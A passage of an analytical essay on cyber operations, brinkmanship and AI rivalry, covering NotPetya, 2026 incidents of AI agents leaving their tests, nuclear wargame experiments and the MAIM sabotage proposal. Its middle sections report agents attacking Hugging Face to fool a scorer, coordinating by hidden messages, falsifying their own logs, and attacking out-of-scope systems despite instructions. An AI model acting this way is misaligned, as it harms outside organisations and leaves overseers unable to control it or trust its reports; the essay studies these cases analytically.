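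NotPetya spread between machines without further instructions, so it could move from a foreign company's office in Ukraine to the rest of the company's network. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to stop work at ports on several continents and reinstall about 45,000 computers, which cost it about $300 million. FedEx lost about as much through a European subsidiary, and the American drug maker Merck lost considerably more. The usual estimate of the total, a rough $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser in 2017, later confirmed to *Wired*. These three companies account for about $1.5 billion of it, and many other victims never published their losses.

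Some of the harm also reached the attacker's own economy. Russia's state-controlled oil company, Rosneft, reported an attack on its servers the same day, though it said production continued.

Nobody outside the Russian government knows whether NotPetya's worldwide spread was a mistake. The attackers used a Ukrainian tax program, which suggests a Ukrainian target, but some security researchers think they also wanted to punish foreign firms for doing business in Ukraine. Either way, the attackers had no known way to recall the code after releasing it.

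Stuxnet also reached computers around the world but, as Borghard and Lonergan point out, did damage only at Natanz. NotPetya's makers took no comparable care to limit the harm. People can also lose control of a program when no hostile state is involved. Experts at a 2025 roundtable, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), recalled the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's program that copied itself much faster than he had intended and clogged thousands of computers.

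### Losing control of damage and of escalation

The United States, Britain and several allies publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. Russia denied responsibility. The White House called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history and promised "international consequences". In March the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Russian intelligence agencies and officers, citing NotPetya alongside interference in the 2016 election. The European Union added sanctions in 2020, and that October American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but none of the officers has stood trial.

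No government publicly responded to NotPetya with force. Several victims were based in NATO countries, and the alliance's secretary general said that week that a cyberattack could in principle trigger its duty of collective defence, but no member asked for that. Insurers argued hardest that NotPetya was an act of war, because they didn't want to pay claims for the damage, and a New Jersey court ruled against them in Merck's case.

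The governments harmed by NotPetya still controlled how they responded, even though Russia may have lost control of the damage. They had months to gather evidence, and then chose penalties that carried little danger of war. Brinkmanship depends on losing control of escalation. The chance that a cyber operation starts a war by spreading is the chance that it spreads multiplied by the chance that some victim then uses force, and in 2017 hardly any victim was likely to do so. Pauly and McDermott's picture of the brink as a series of ledges fits NotPetya better than Schelling's slope, because leaders still had to decide what to do after the accident had happened.

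They might have decided differently if the accident had been worse. Most of the harm was financial, but the code also reached an American hospital network, and nothing in its design prevented it from killing patients. Ukraine, the country with the strongest grievance, was already fighting Russian-backed forces in its east and had no good military option. A single case in which nobody seems to have died is weak evidence of how a nuclear-armed government would react if a similar accident killed hundreds of its citizens.

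### AI agents that left their tests

At the 2025 roundtable, experts noted that AI systems had bypassed safeguards only in controlled experiments. Within a year, this was no longer true. The largest incident began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks, intending each to work alone. Some tasks were impossible, and the agents stuck with them looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another.

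The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, agents had found a way to cheat on the whole set of tasks within four hours. But they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got their answers, so they looked for a way to fool it. They therefore attacked an outside company largely because of a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack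 was outside the scope of their task but took part anyway.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI published its own report the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen that report beforehand and did not check its claims.

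The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar experience that summer. It found that AI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Two of these actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI, and the rest involved models from another company. The instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. But AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The software developer Simon Willison found the outcome entirely unsurprising under those conditions.

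AISI then tested later models in a simulation, where they could not reach live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. AISI had again switched off the filters. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer. AISI's main caveat is that a model may behave differently if it notices signs that it is in a simulation.

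Willison's objection is reasonable for the summer runs, where AISI had removed most of the barriers. It explains less about the simulations with clearer instructions, and OpenAI had at least intended to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In another case, which Anthropic disclosed in July, its Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during tests after a mistake left the test environment connected to the internet. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health statistics and opened non-public files. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

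None of these was a state operation. They show that capable agents sometimes go beyond their instructions. But an intelligence service would choose its own models, instructions and safeguards, so outsiders can't say how often its agents would do the same.

### Evidence that states use such agents

The best-known public evidence is Anthropic's November 2025 report on an espionage campaign. Anthropic had detected the campaign two months earlier and attributed it with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a few important decisions.

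Outside researchers doubted parts of this. Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would have let other defenders check its account, and it had a commercial interest in presenting its model as powerful and its monitoring as effective. It also had to correct an early claim that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second. By Anthropic's own account, Claude often exaggerated its results, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The report is reasonable evidence that somebody used an AI agent for espionage, but weaker evidence of how much the agent did alone. Outsiders cannot verify the link to China. Nothing in the report suggests that the agent left its operators' control.

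States have more reason to use agents now than they did then. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it.

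The conditions again favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network while they worked, and a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than the designers intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

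A government whose AI agents could gain access in a day might begin an operation during a crisis, without the long preparation that Borghard and Lonergan describe. It would then know much less about the target than a team that had spent years inside, and so be less able to predict what the operation might damage.

### Whether agents would add real chance

NotPetya copied itself wherever it could, but an AI agent chooses its next step to suit its task, so it is more like a subordinate than a worm. Pauly and McDermott list leaders' loss of control over subordinates as one source of chance in a nuclear crisis. AISI's simulations give a small example of this kind of loss of control. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the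 reply was probably automated.

AI agents are only partly comparable to the subordinates who worry scholars of nuclear crises. Those subordinates had weapons they could fire, while an agent inside a computer network can only spread an intrusion further or damage more machines than its commanders wanted.

An agent could still make the rival more likely to use force by entering a network the rival considers vital. Suppose a state sends agents to disrupt a rival's AI data centre. The routes might run through a supplier, the local power company, or a cloud provider that also serves the rival's armed forces. An agent that went through the cloud provider would have made the kind of intrusion that Buchanan and Cunningham thought most dangerous to discover in a crisis, and nobody in its own government would have ordered it. This is a more plausible way for agents to add chance to a crisis than a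 worldwide outbreak like NotPetya, because it could happen without much visible damage.

Using many agents would increase the danger. If a state ran ten agents that acted independently of one another, each with Astra's rate of 29.2 percent, the chance that at least one would complete an attack outside its scope would be about 97 percent. At Sol's rate of 6.3 percent, it would be about 48 percent. These figures are only illustrations, since AISI measured one kind of behaviour in one artificial setting. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also worked together, so the assumption of independence could be badly wrong.

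Brinkmanship works only within a narrow band of risk, and a state would need better numbers than these to hit it. Three successive OpenAI models went out of scope in zero, 6.3 and 29.2 percent of AISI's runs, so a state couldn't safely infer how a new model would behave from how the last one did. Test results would help only if the agents behaved in a rival's network as they had in the test.

Most intelligence services would presumably try to remove this uncertainty. They could keep people in charge of important steps, as the operators in Anthropic's account apparently did, or block the agents' routes out of the target network. These precautions would reduce the speed that makes agents attractive, so a government in a hurry might skip them. The better the precautions worked, the more the operation would resemble ordinary sabotage, in which a person decides how far it goes.

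A reckless state could instead let its rival know that its agents were hard to control. After the incidents of 2026, the rival might well believe it. But the rival could then demand that the state shut the agents down, and as long as the state could do so, its threat would be an ordinary one. The Hugging Face attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, which suggests that whoever controls the computers running the agents can usually stop them.

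The operator first has to notice, though. OpenAI's agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, but the company concluded only on 20 July that they were probably responsible, according to its technical report. For about a week, nobody could call the attack off or explain it. If agents do add chance to a state's operation, they would add the most during such an interval.

### An accident that looks like an attack

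Hugging Face didn't know who had broken into its systems until OpenAI came forward. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* notes this and quotes Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, as saying that people would have considered the attack "an act of cyberwarfare" if a Chinese model had carried it out. It also describes a hypothetical case in which a group with no government ties uses an AI agent to black out part of the United States, when many influential Americans would be quick to suspect China.

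The break-in at the Australian health portal is the closest real example so far, because an American company's agent entered a foreign government's systems. Australia is an American ally and the portal held statistics, so the incident was only an embarrassment. If a Chinese company's agent had entered an American military supplier's systems during a dispute over Taiwan, Chinese officials might not have known themselves that it was an accident, and they would have found it much harder to persuade Washington that it was.

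The publicity given to these incidents may make it easier to believe a government that blames an intrusion on a runaway AI. In 2024 that explanation would have sounded absurd. Now a rival would have to take it seriously, and might wait for more information before retaliating. But a government that had ordered the intrusion could give the same explanation. If states began to use it as an excuse, victims would soon stop believing it, even when it was true.

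A government could try to prove its innocence by sharing the agents' records, as OpenAI did with METR. But its rival might suspect that officials had edited them, and the agents could have altered them too. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own records and had falsified parts of them in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. Checking the records would also take time. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, METR's investigators needed several visits over more than two weeks to reach conclusions they still call preliminary.

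All this makes mistaken retaliation possible but doesn't show that it is likely. Governments have tolerated many deliberate intrusions, and none is publicly known to have used force over an accidental one. After the Trump–Xi meeting in November, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start a war are still lacking. He wants governments to work them out before they pay "a terrible price".

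### The American-Chinese channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The Chinese State Council referred to "AI incidents", while the White House wrote "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence". The two governments also created a broader dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

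Two months later, the channel did not seem to be working yet. In early November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that in the same speech he announced an agreement to establish it. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks but mentions no working channel. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA, no written statement included that agreement.

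The details will determine whether the channel is useful. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end. The definition matters because each government might want to leave out its own espionage, yet a rival might mistake an agent that strays during a spying mission for an attack. Kahn (2026), in *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline*, also asks who will answer the call. The worry is practical because Beijing refused a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

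*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the research group IAPS, proposes a lightweight but formal system through which the two governments would notify each other of incidents and share information, which it considers relatively achievable. The system would give officials a routine to follow before a crisis, when neither government has much to lose by reporting an accident. But Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in *The Straits Times*, thinks it unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. Along with a denial, the message would have to include something the other side could check quickly, such as a list of the systems the agents had entered. Defenders could then look for the agents there and see whether their activity had stopped.

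Sending such a list during a covert operation would mean giving up the operation. A government might do that to avoid a war, but probably only once it was sure the rival had found the agents. A government using the danger for leverage would have even less reason to send the list early, since a prompt and convincing explanation would remove the fear it was relying on.

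## What players did in wargames and survey experiments

No two nuclear-armed peers have used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis, as Fischerkeller pointed out, so researchers have had to invent such crises. In a wargame, people usually play a country's leaders and decide together how to respond to events. In a survey experiment, each person reads a scenario alone and answers questions about it, and the researchers randomly vary some detail to see whether the answers change.

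### A nuclear crisis with two cards

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran one of the first large experimental wargames, with 580 players in 115 teams. They studied what leaders would do if hackers could get into the networks that carry orders to nuclear forces. Earlier scholars had suggested three answers. Leaders who feared for their own network might strike first, before they lost the ability to strike at all. The uncertainty might instead make leaders cautious. Or leaders might become aggressive because they were confident they could disable the rival's weapons.

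Each team of four to six players played the cabinet of a country called Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, was equally strong and also had nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a disputed border region and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and players learned that it was considering using them first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from sixteen possible actions and explaining their aims. The two scenarios together took about three hours.

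Each team also received two cards, one saying whether it had a cyber exploit, a way into Other State's nuclear command network that would cut off that state's ability to launch, and the other saying whether Our State was vulnerable to the same kind of attack. The researchers assigned the cards at random, which produced four groups. Both cards said, in nearly the same words, that the attack would probably succeed, that nobody knew how long its effects would last, and that the victim might eventually work out who was responsible. The wording therefore would not explain the difference if teams treated an exploit as more reliable than a vulnerability.

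### Which teams used nuclear weapons

In the first scenario, most teams relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations, and none used nuclear weapons. In the second, 85 percent of teams ordered air attacks and 81 percent put their nuclear forces on alert, but only 9 percent used nuclear weapons. One player who wanted to use them reported that the team had overruled and impeached its head of state.

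| What the team's cards gave it | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | none |
| Neither | 28% | none |

Each group had only about 29 teams on average, so these percentages represent few teams. Roughly six teams with only the exploit used nuclear weapons, as did roughly three with both cards. If the exploit made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from the half of the teams that held it would be less than 1 in 500, so this result is probably not luck. The gap in nuclear alerts in the first scenario could be luck, because it is only three or four teams per group.

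### Fearing a vulnerability and trusting an exploit

The vulnerability did not cause a rush to strike first. Among players whose teams had a vulnerability and no exploit, 60 percent said in the first scenario that the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48 percent said so in the second. No team cited fear of being hacked in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons. This makes sense, because a leader who suspects that hackers are in the command network may think it dangerous to wait, but can't be sure that an order to strike first would get through either.

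Teams with an exploit were much less troubled by doubt. In the second scenario, 82 percent of teams with only the exploit used it, as did 92 percent of those that were also vulnerable. Many players thought the exploit was less escalatory than an air strike because it was covert. Being vulnerable held some teams back at first. In the first scenario, 45 percent of teams with only the exploit used it, and teams that were also vulnerable used it about half as often. This restraint disappeared once Other State had invaded.

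The exploit was most dangerous as part of a larger attack. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to disable Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the exploit, nineteen combined it with other means such as air strikes, and four planned to attack without it. One team intended to hack the command network, destroy the nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and make Other State surrender. In such combined plans, the exploit made air strikes look feasible, whereas a cyberattack that replaces an air strike, as some scholars think happened in June 2019, might lower the risk of war.

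The players' confidence was hard to justify. In The Record's interview *Wargames director Jackie Schneider on why cyber is one of the most interesting scholarly puzzles*, Schneider says networks change so often that an attack that worked two hours ago may fail when someone orders it. Yet a little over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit planned to attack Other State's command network in the second scenario.

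Some vulnerable teams planned to automate the decision to retaliate, or to let lower-level commanders make it, so that hackers could not block the order. Schneider and her colleagues found this alarming. One team planned to tell its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on the command network, and to inform Other State of this.

That plan is the closest thing in the game to what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance, because the country's leaders would no longer fully control whether the weapons were fired. The threat was nuclear, and it came from the side that feared being hacked. So even a cyber operation that carries no risk of its own could create a shared danger if the target responds by giving up some control over its weapons. The saboteur would not have chosen the size of that risk, and might not know about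 it unless the target announced it, as this team planned to.

### What the shape of a network changes

The game gave every exploit the same enormous power. Schneider and colleagues admitted that a state would probably be this vulnerable only if it ran its nuclear forces through a highly centralised network with few backups. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) focuses on network structure, which she argues earlier work had overlooked.

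Suppose that a hundred sensors send their warnings through two processing centres. An attacker who disables five sensors removes a twentieth of the information, but one who disables a single centre may remove half. Central hubs make a network fast and easy to control, and they also give an attacker something worth hitting. Schneider combines this with a second question, whether the network serves only nuclear forces or conventional ones as well. That gives four possibilities:

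- A few large hubs that serve only nuclear forces make a deliberate first strike most tempting, because the attacker can be fairly sure what it is hitting and that the loss will matter.
- A few large hubs that also serve conventional forces carry the highest risk of inadvertent escalation. An attacker may hit one to win a conventional battle, and the victim may see the start of a nuclear attack.
- Many small, well-connected parts that serve both kinds of forces are hard to knock out, but so complicated that accidents become the main danger.
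- Many small parts that serve only nuclear forces are the safest arrangement against hackers, and the most expensive and least efficient.

This changes the lesson of the game in two ways. First, an exploit like the one on the cards would be rare, because Schneider thinks the central command posts would be the hardest targets to get into as well as the most dangerous to attack. Second, she now worries more about accidents than about a deliberate strike. The attack she considers both likely and dangerous is one that alters data, so that operators stop trusting what the system shows them. If forces are already on alert and commanders have authority to fire, a small error might be enough to make them fire. She keeps the earlier finding about overconfidence, and thinks overconfidence is especially dangerous when an exploit threatens a rival's ability to retaliate.

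The article offers hypotheses and contains no new games. Some of the evidence it cites also makes the accident it warns about seem less likely, since wargames and Cold War history suggest people are very cautious about nuclear false alarms. That caution only helps if a person is still making the decision, and some of the vulnerable teams in the game wanted to take people out of it.

Her argument also suggests that an intruder who reached the one data centre on which a rival's AI training run depended would have something like the exploit in the game. An intruder would have much less reason for confidence if the project were spread over many sites.

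### Whether people want revenge for a cyberattack

Sarah Kreps and Schneider studied the public's reaction in a survey experiment published in 2019. If only the damage mattered, people should want the same retaliation for a cyberattack as for a physical attack that did equal harm. In Schneider's summary, they concluded that cyber operations may not stir the same emotions as more overt uses of state power. Research from that year also suggested that the American public might press its leaders to keep a cyber conflict under control, according to *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019).

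Schneider suspects the reason is that cyberattacks have to be investigated. Everyone can see what happened after a bombing, but after a cyberattack someone has to establish whether a system simply failed or a person caused the failure, and whether that person meant to. She told The Record that this work puts some emotional distance between the victim and the attack. If she is right, the anger that Pauly and McDermott consider a source of chance in a nuclear crisis would be weaker after a cyberattack.

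That would make sabotage less useful for brinkmanship, but officials' reactions matter too. Few voters would know that a training run had failed. The officials who did know might believe that their country had just lost its lead over a rival, and a survey of the public can't measure how angry they would be.

### Whether cyber options calm a crisis

The survey behind Jensen and Valeriano's 2019 brief for the Atlantic Council also tested a related question, whether people escalate less when they can respond by cyber means. The polling company YouGov presented about 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel with a crisis over territory between two invented nuclear powers, Green and Purple. For about half of the respondents, the crisis began with a cyber incident, and about half could choose cyber responses. The researchers varied the two conditions independently, as in the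 card game.

Only 9.9 percent of participants in the United States, 5.5 percent in Israel and 15.8 percent in Russia wanted to escalate. Jensen and Valeriano concluded that cyber operations are not inherently escalatory and offer a way out of a crisis.

Their own counts support the first half of that conclusion much better than the second. Across the three countries, 157 of the 1,495 people whose crisis began with a cyber incident chose to escalate, compared with 154 of the 1,498 whose crisis did not, so a cyber incident evidently didn't make people more likely to escalate. Having cyber options didn't make them more peaceful. In groups of almost equal size, 156 people escalated with those options and 155 without them. The share who wanted to de-escalate was 46 percent with cyber options and 45 percent without.

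Jensen and Valeriano make an exception for the Russians, who they say de-escalated more when they had cyber options (53 percent) than when they did not (49 percent). With 500 people in each group, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in eight.

Having cyber options affected how people responded. Among Americans who wanted a proportional response, 42 percent chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options and 27 percent when they did. Jensen and Valeriano compare this to June 2019, when a cyberattack took the place of armed force. But people with cyber options had more to choose from, and the Americans among them also made less use of private diplomatic warnings, sanctions and propaganda. The show of force declined the most, so its drop may reflect some real substitution as well as the longer list of options.

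Later work more strongly supports the idea that cyber operations can reduce escalation. *How cyber operations can reduce escalation pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) used wargames in which evenly matched rivals faced a military dispute. Chance again determined whether the crisis began with a cyberattack and whether players had cyber responses available. Players with cyber responses escalated less because they used them in place of other actions. Players without them took more conventional and more escalatory steps, regardless of how the crisis began.

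A wargame may detect an effect that a survey misses because players are more attentive. When Schneider and her colleagues gave the same scenario to players in an online version of their game and to people taking a survey, 97.5 percent of the players answered questions about it correctly, compared with 73 percent of the survey respondents. People who misread the scenario add noise to the results, which can hide a real difference.

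In a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Fischerkeller objected that the earlier claims were extrapolations, because the researchers had not designed their studies to test whether cyber operations calm a military crisis. This is a fair criticism of the 2019 survey, which recorded what people would do to a rival but had nobody play the rival. Whether a crisis calms down depends at least as much on how the target takes the attack.

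### Why the games disagree

Players in some games have been much more reluctant to use cyber weapons than the teams in the 580-player game. Schneider had earlier studied official American wargames held between 2011 and 2016. According to the Atlantic Council brief, players in those games used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes had begun, and some feared that hacking would raise the risk of nuclear war. In the 580-player game, many teams used their exploit in the first scenario, when there was little fighting.

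Attitudes may have changed as cyber operations became routine. Government officials also made up much of the earlier groups of players but only a minority of the later ones. A team given a card describing a powerful weapon may assume that the organisers want it used.

The scenario can affect the results as much as the players do. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a game called Netwar, in which players acted as a government, a paramilitary group, a multinational company and a network of hackers competing within a weak and corrupt state. The government hacked its opponents at home, and opposition groups stole sensitive information and threatened to leak it. In a related survey of 800 people, about 43 percent chose to limit escalation, but the result seemed to depend on the country's type of government, which an experiment about two stable countries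 with firm control of their forces would not show.

### What the 580-player game can support

Schneider and her colleagues deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful. Previous research had found that cyber operations rarely change how people behave. If even an extreme version had no effect, the researchers could be confident that a weaker one wouldn't either.

This reasoning works well for the finding about fear, but it doesn't work for the one about overconfidence. Teams with only the vulnerability believed a rival could switch off their entire nuclear force, yet none used nuclear weapons, so a smaller vulnerability would presumably be even less likely to make such a team strike first. A nearly perfect exploit made some teams bolder, but an ordinary exploit, which might fail or affect only part of the target, could have a much smaller effect, so the game gives something like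 an upper limit on how much bolder an exploit makes teams.

The teams that attacked without an exploit are also hard to interpret. Schneider and her colleagues take them as a sign that people overrate cyber weapons. But these teams had also received a card, stating that they had no access to Other State's nuclear command network, and the card may have given them the idea of attacking it. Some may have meant that they would try to gain access, which would be optimistic during an invasion but not unreasonable.

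The players were more experienced than the students used in many experiments. Over half had worked for at least fifteen years, and they included naval officers, nuclear specialists, Silicon Valley technologists and a former head of state. Schneider told The Record that experts and other players handle a crisis in much the same way, with cyber experts differing mainly in detail. But 71 percent of the players were American, and the list of other nationalities includes no Chinese or Russians. The survey of three countries found larger differences between nationalities than any effect of cyber options, so the players' nationalities matter for any conclusion about a contest between Washington and Beijing.

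No lives were at stake in these games, which could bias the results in either direction. Players might take risks they would never take with real lives, or might act more responsibly than frightened leaders because colleagues were watching. Schelling, who took part in official wargames in the 1960s, recalled that players came to treat the crisis as something that was real or could be. But a three-hour game can't reproduce the exhaustion of a long crisis, or the fear and humiliation that Pauly and McDermott think make leaders unpredictable.

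For a study of brinkmanship, the game's largest gap is that the opponent never responds to what the teams do. The researchers gave every team the same second scenario, whatever it had done in the first, so that they could compare the teams fairly. The game therefore shows that many teams would attack a rival's nuclear command network, but not whether the rival would back down, fail to notice, or launch.

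More games with live opponents would help, but they are slow and expensive to run. Language models could play thousands of rounds cheaply, but Schneider, who has tried using AI in her games, doesn't trust them as substitutes for people. She says most of their answers may resemble human ones, but now and then a model uses nuclear weapons early in the conflict.

### Testing sabotage in an AI rivalry

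The players in these experiments managed military or political crises, and none had to decide what to do about a rival's AI project. The Intelligence Rising exercises and RAND's games on advanced AI are closer to that subject. Whether such games can provide evidence about sabotage depends on how their designers set them up and what they record.

The number of times players chose sabotage would be hard to interpret without knowing whether they had other choices, such as negotiating or speeding up their own project. It would also matter whether a separate team played the target. That team would need to learn about the damage as a real owner would, perhaps from a training run that failed for no obvious reason. The organisers could then see whether the team suspected its rival, and whether it gave up the project, repaired the damage quietly or retaliated.

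Researchers would also need to run many games. If 10 percent of teams used military force in a crisis over AI, and discovering sabotage raised this to 20 percent, researchers would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even that doubling. Schneider and her colleagues had 115 teams in total after two years of games. A few sessions with well-informed players could still reveal options that nobody had considered, but researchers could not use them to measure a risk precisely enough for a government to know whether it was inside the narrow band where brinkmanship works.

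## The proposal to deter rival AI projects by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They argued that if one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, and that states expecting this would be less likely to try.

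The paper predicts that governments will use the threat of sabotage to deter rival AI projects, whether or not anyone advises them to. It recommends that they make this deterrence more orderly, arguing that a world in which each side can disable the other's projects is safer than an unrestrained race. Critics have mostly attacked the prediction, especially the assumption that sabotage would stop a project.

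### Why states might refuse to let a rival finish

In this debate, superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the case for MAIM and reply to its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could design new weapons faster than others could respond, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not trust its promises to use the system peacefully, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival.

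A small lead could become a large one through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. If a leader six months ahead sped up its research tenfold and its rival did not speed up, the leader would do five years' work in the next six months while the rival did six months' work. The lead would then be five years. People might also lose control of systems developed this way, which would give even the leader's allies a reason to worry.

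In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of IAPS, the group that proposed the incident channel, doubt that such a gap would open. They thought at the time that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model. They also expect nuclear powers to be able to protect their weapons from an AI-enabled first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments can't base their security on the hope that the leading AI companies are wrong about automated research.

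This is a good reply in defence of the prediction, because MAIM only requires governments to fear a decisive lead, whether or not one is possible. However, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If so, Beijing might not fear a project that Washington would find alarming, and so might not react to it.

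### From espionage to physical attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect sabotage to follow a series of steps they call an escalation ladder. A state starts with espionage, because it has to find out what its rival is building and where. It then moves to covert sabotage like Stuxnet, such as corrupting a model or its training data. If that is not enough, the state may turn to open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's power supply, and then to physical attacks on the data centres. The final step is wider hostilities, which threaten things unrelated to AI.

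Each step gives the owner a chance to back down before the next one and lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough. The paper favours cyber means over physical force because they are relatively easy to use against today's projects and less likely to start a war.

Delaney concludes from this preference that anyone who wants MAIM to work should want AI companies to stop short of the strongest possible security, so that an alarmed rival can use a cyberattack and does not have to consider missiles. His list of possible attacks includes more extreme options than most, such as assassinating researchers and setting off a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across a continent. He thinks the likelihood that China would use a method falls steeply as the methods get more extreme.

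The paper's other recommendations are meant to make the threats more predictable. Governments would tell each other which AI activities they consider intolerable, build data centres far from cities, and avoid fortifying them in ways that a rival might see as preparation for a bid for dominance. In time they would accept inspections, so that neither side had to depend on spies.

### Prevention in place of retaliation

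The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate after an attack. The sabotage threatened under MAIM is supposed to keep the project from succeeding, so it has to come before the harm. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence reliable. An attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons would survive the attack and very probably reach their targets. The weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks four of these conditions and may lack the other three.

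Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging a preventive scheme by the standards of a retaliatory one. A state that disables a project early does not need weapons that can survive an attack, and the risk of sabotage can deter a builder who will never learn who carried it out. That answers two of the seven points fairly well, but it makes some of the others more pressing. A state that threatens prevention has to notice the project, judge it correctly and disable it in time, whereas one that threatens retaliation can wait until bombs have landed. The builder also has to recognise that it has been sabotaged.

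Strategists call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project deterrence by denial, because it aims to convince the rival that the project will fail. Under deterrence by punishment, the rival is meant to believe that it will end up worse off even if its plan succeeds. Denial alone is not brinkmanship, since a state that could reliably stop a project would not need to threaten its rival with a shared disaster.

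### Seeing a dangerous project in time

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons why a government might not see what its rival is doing.

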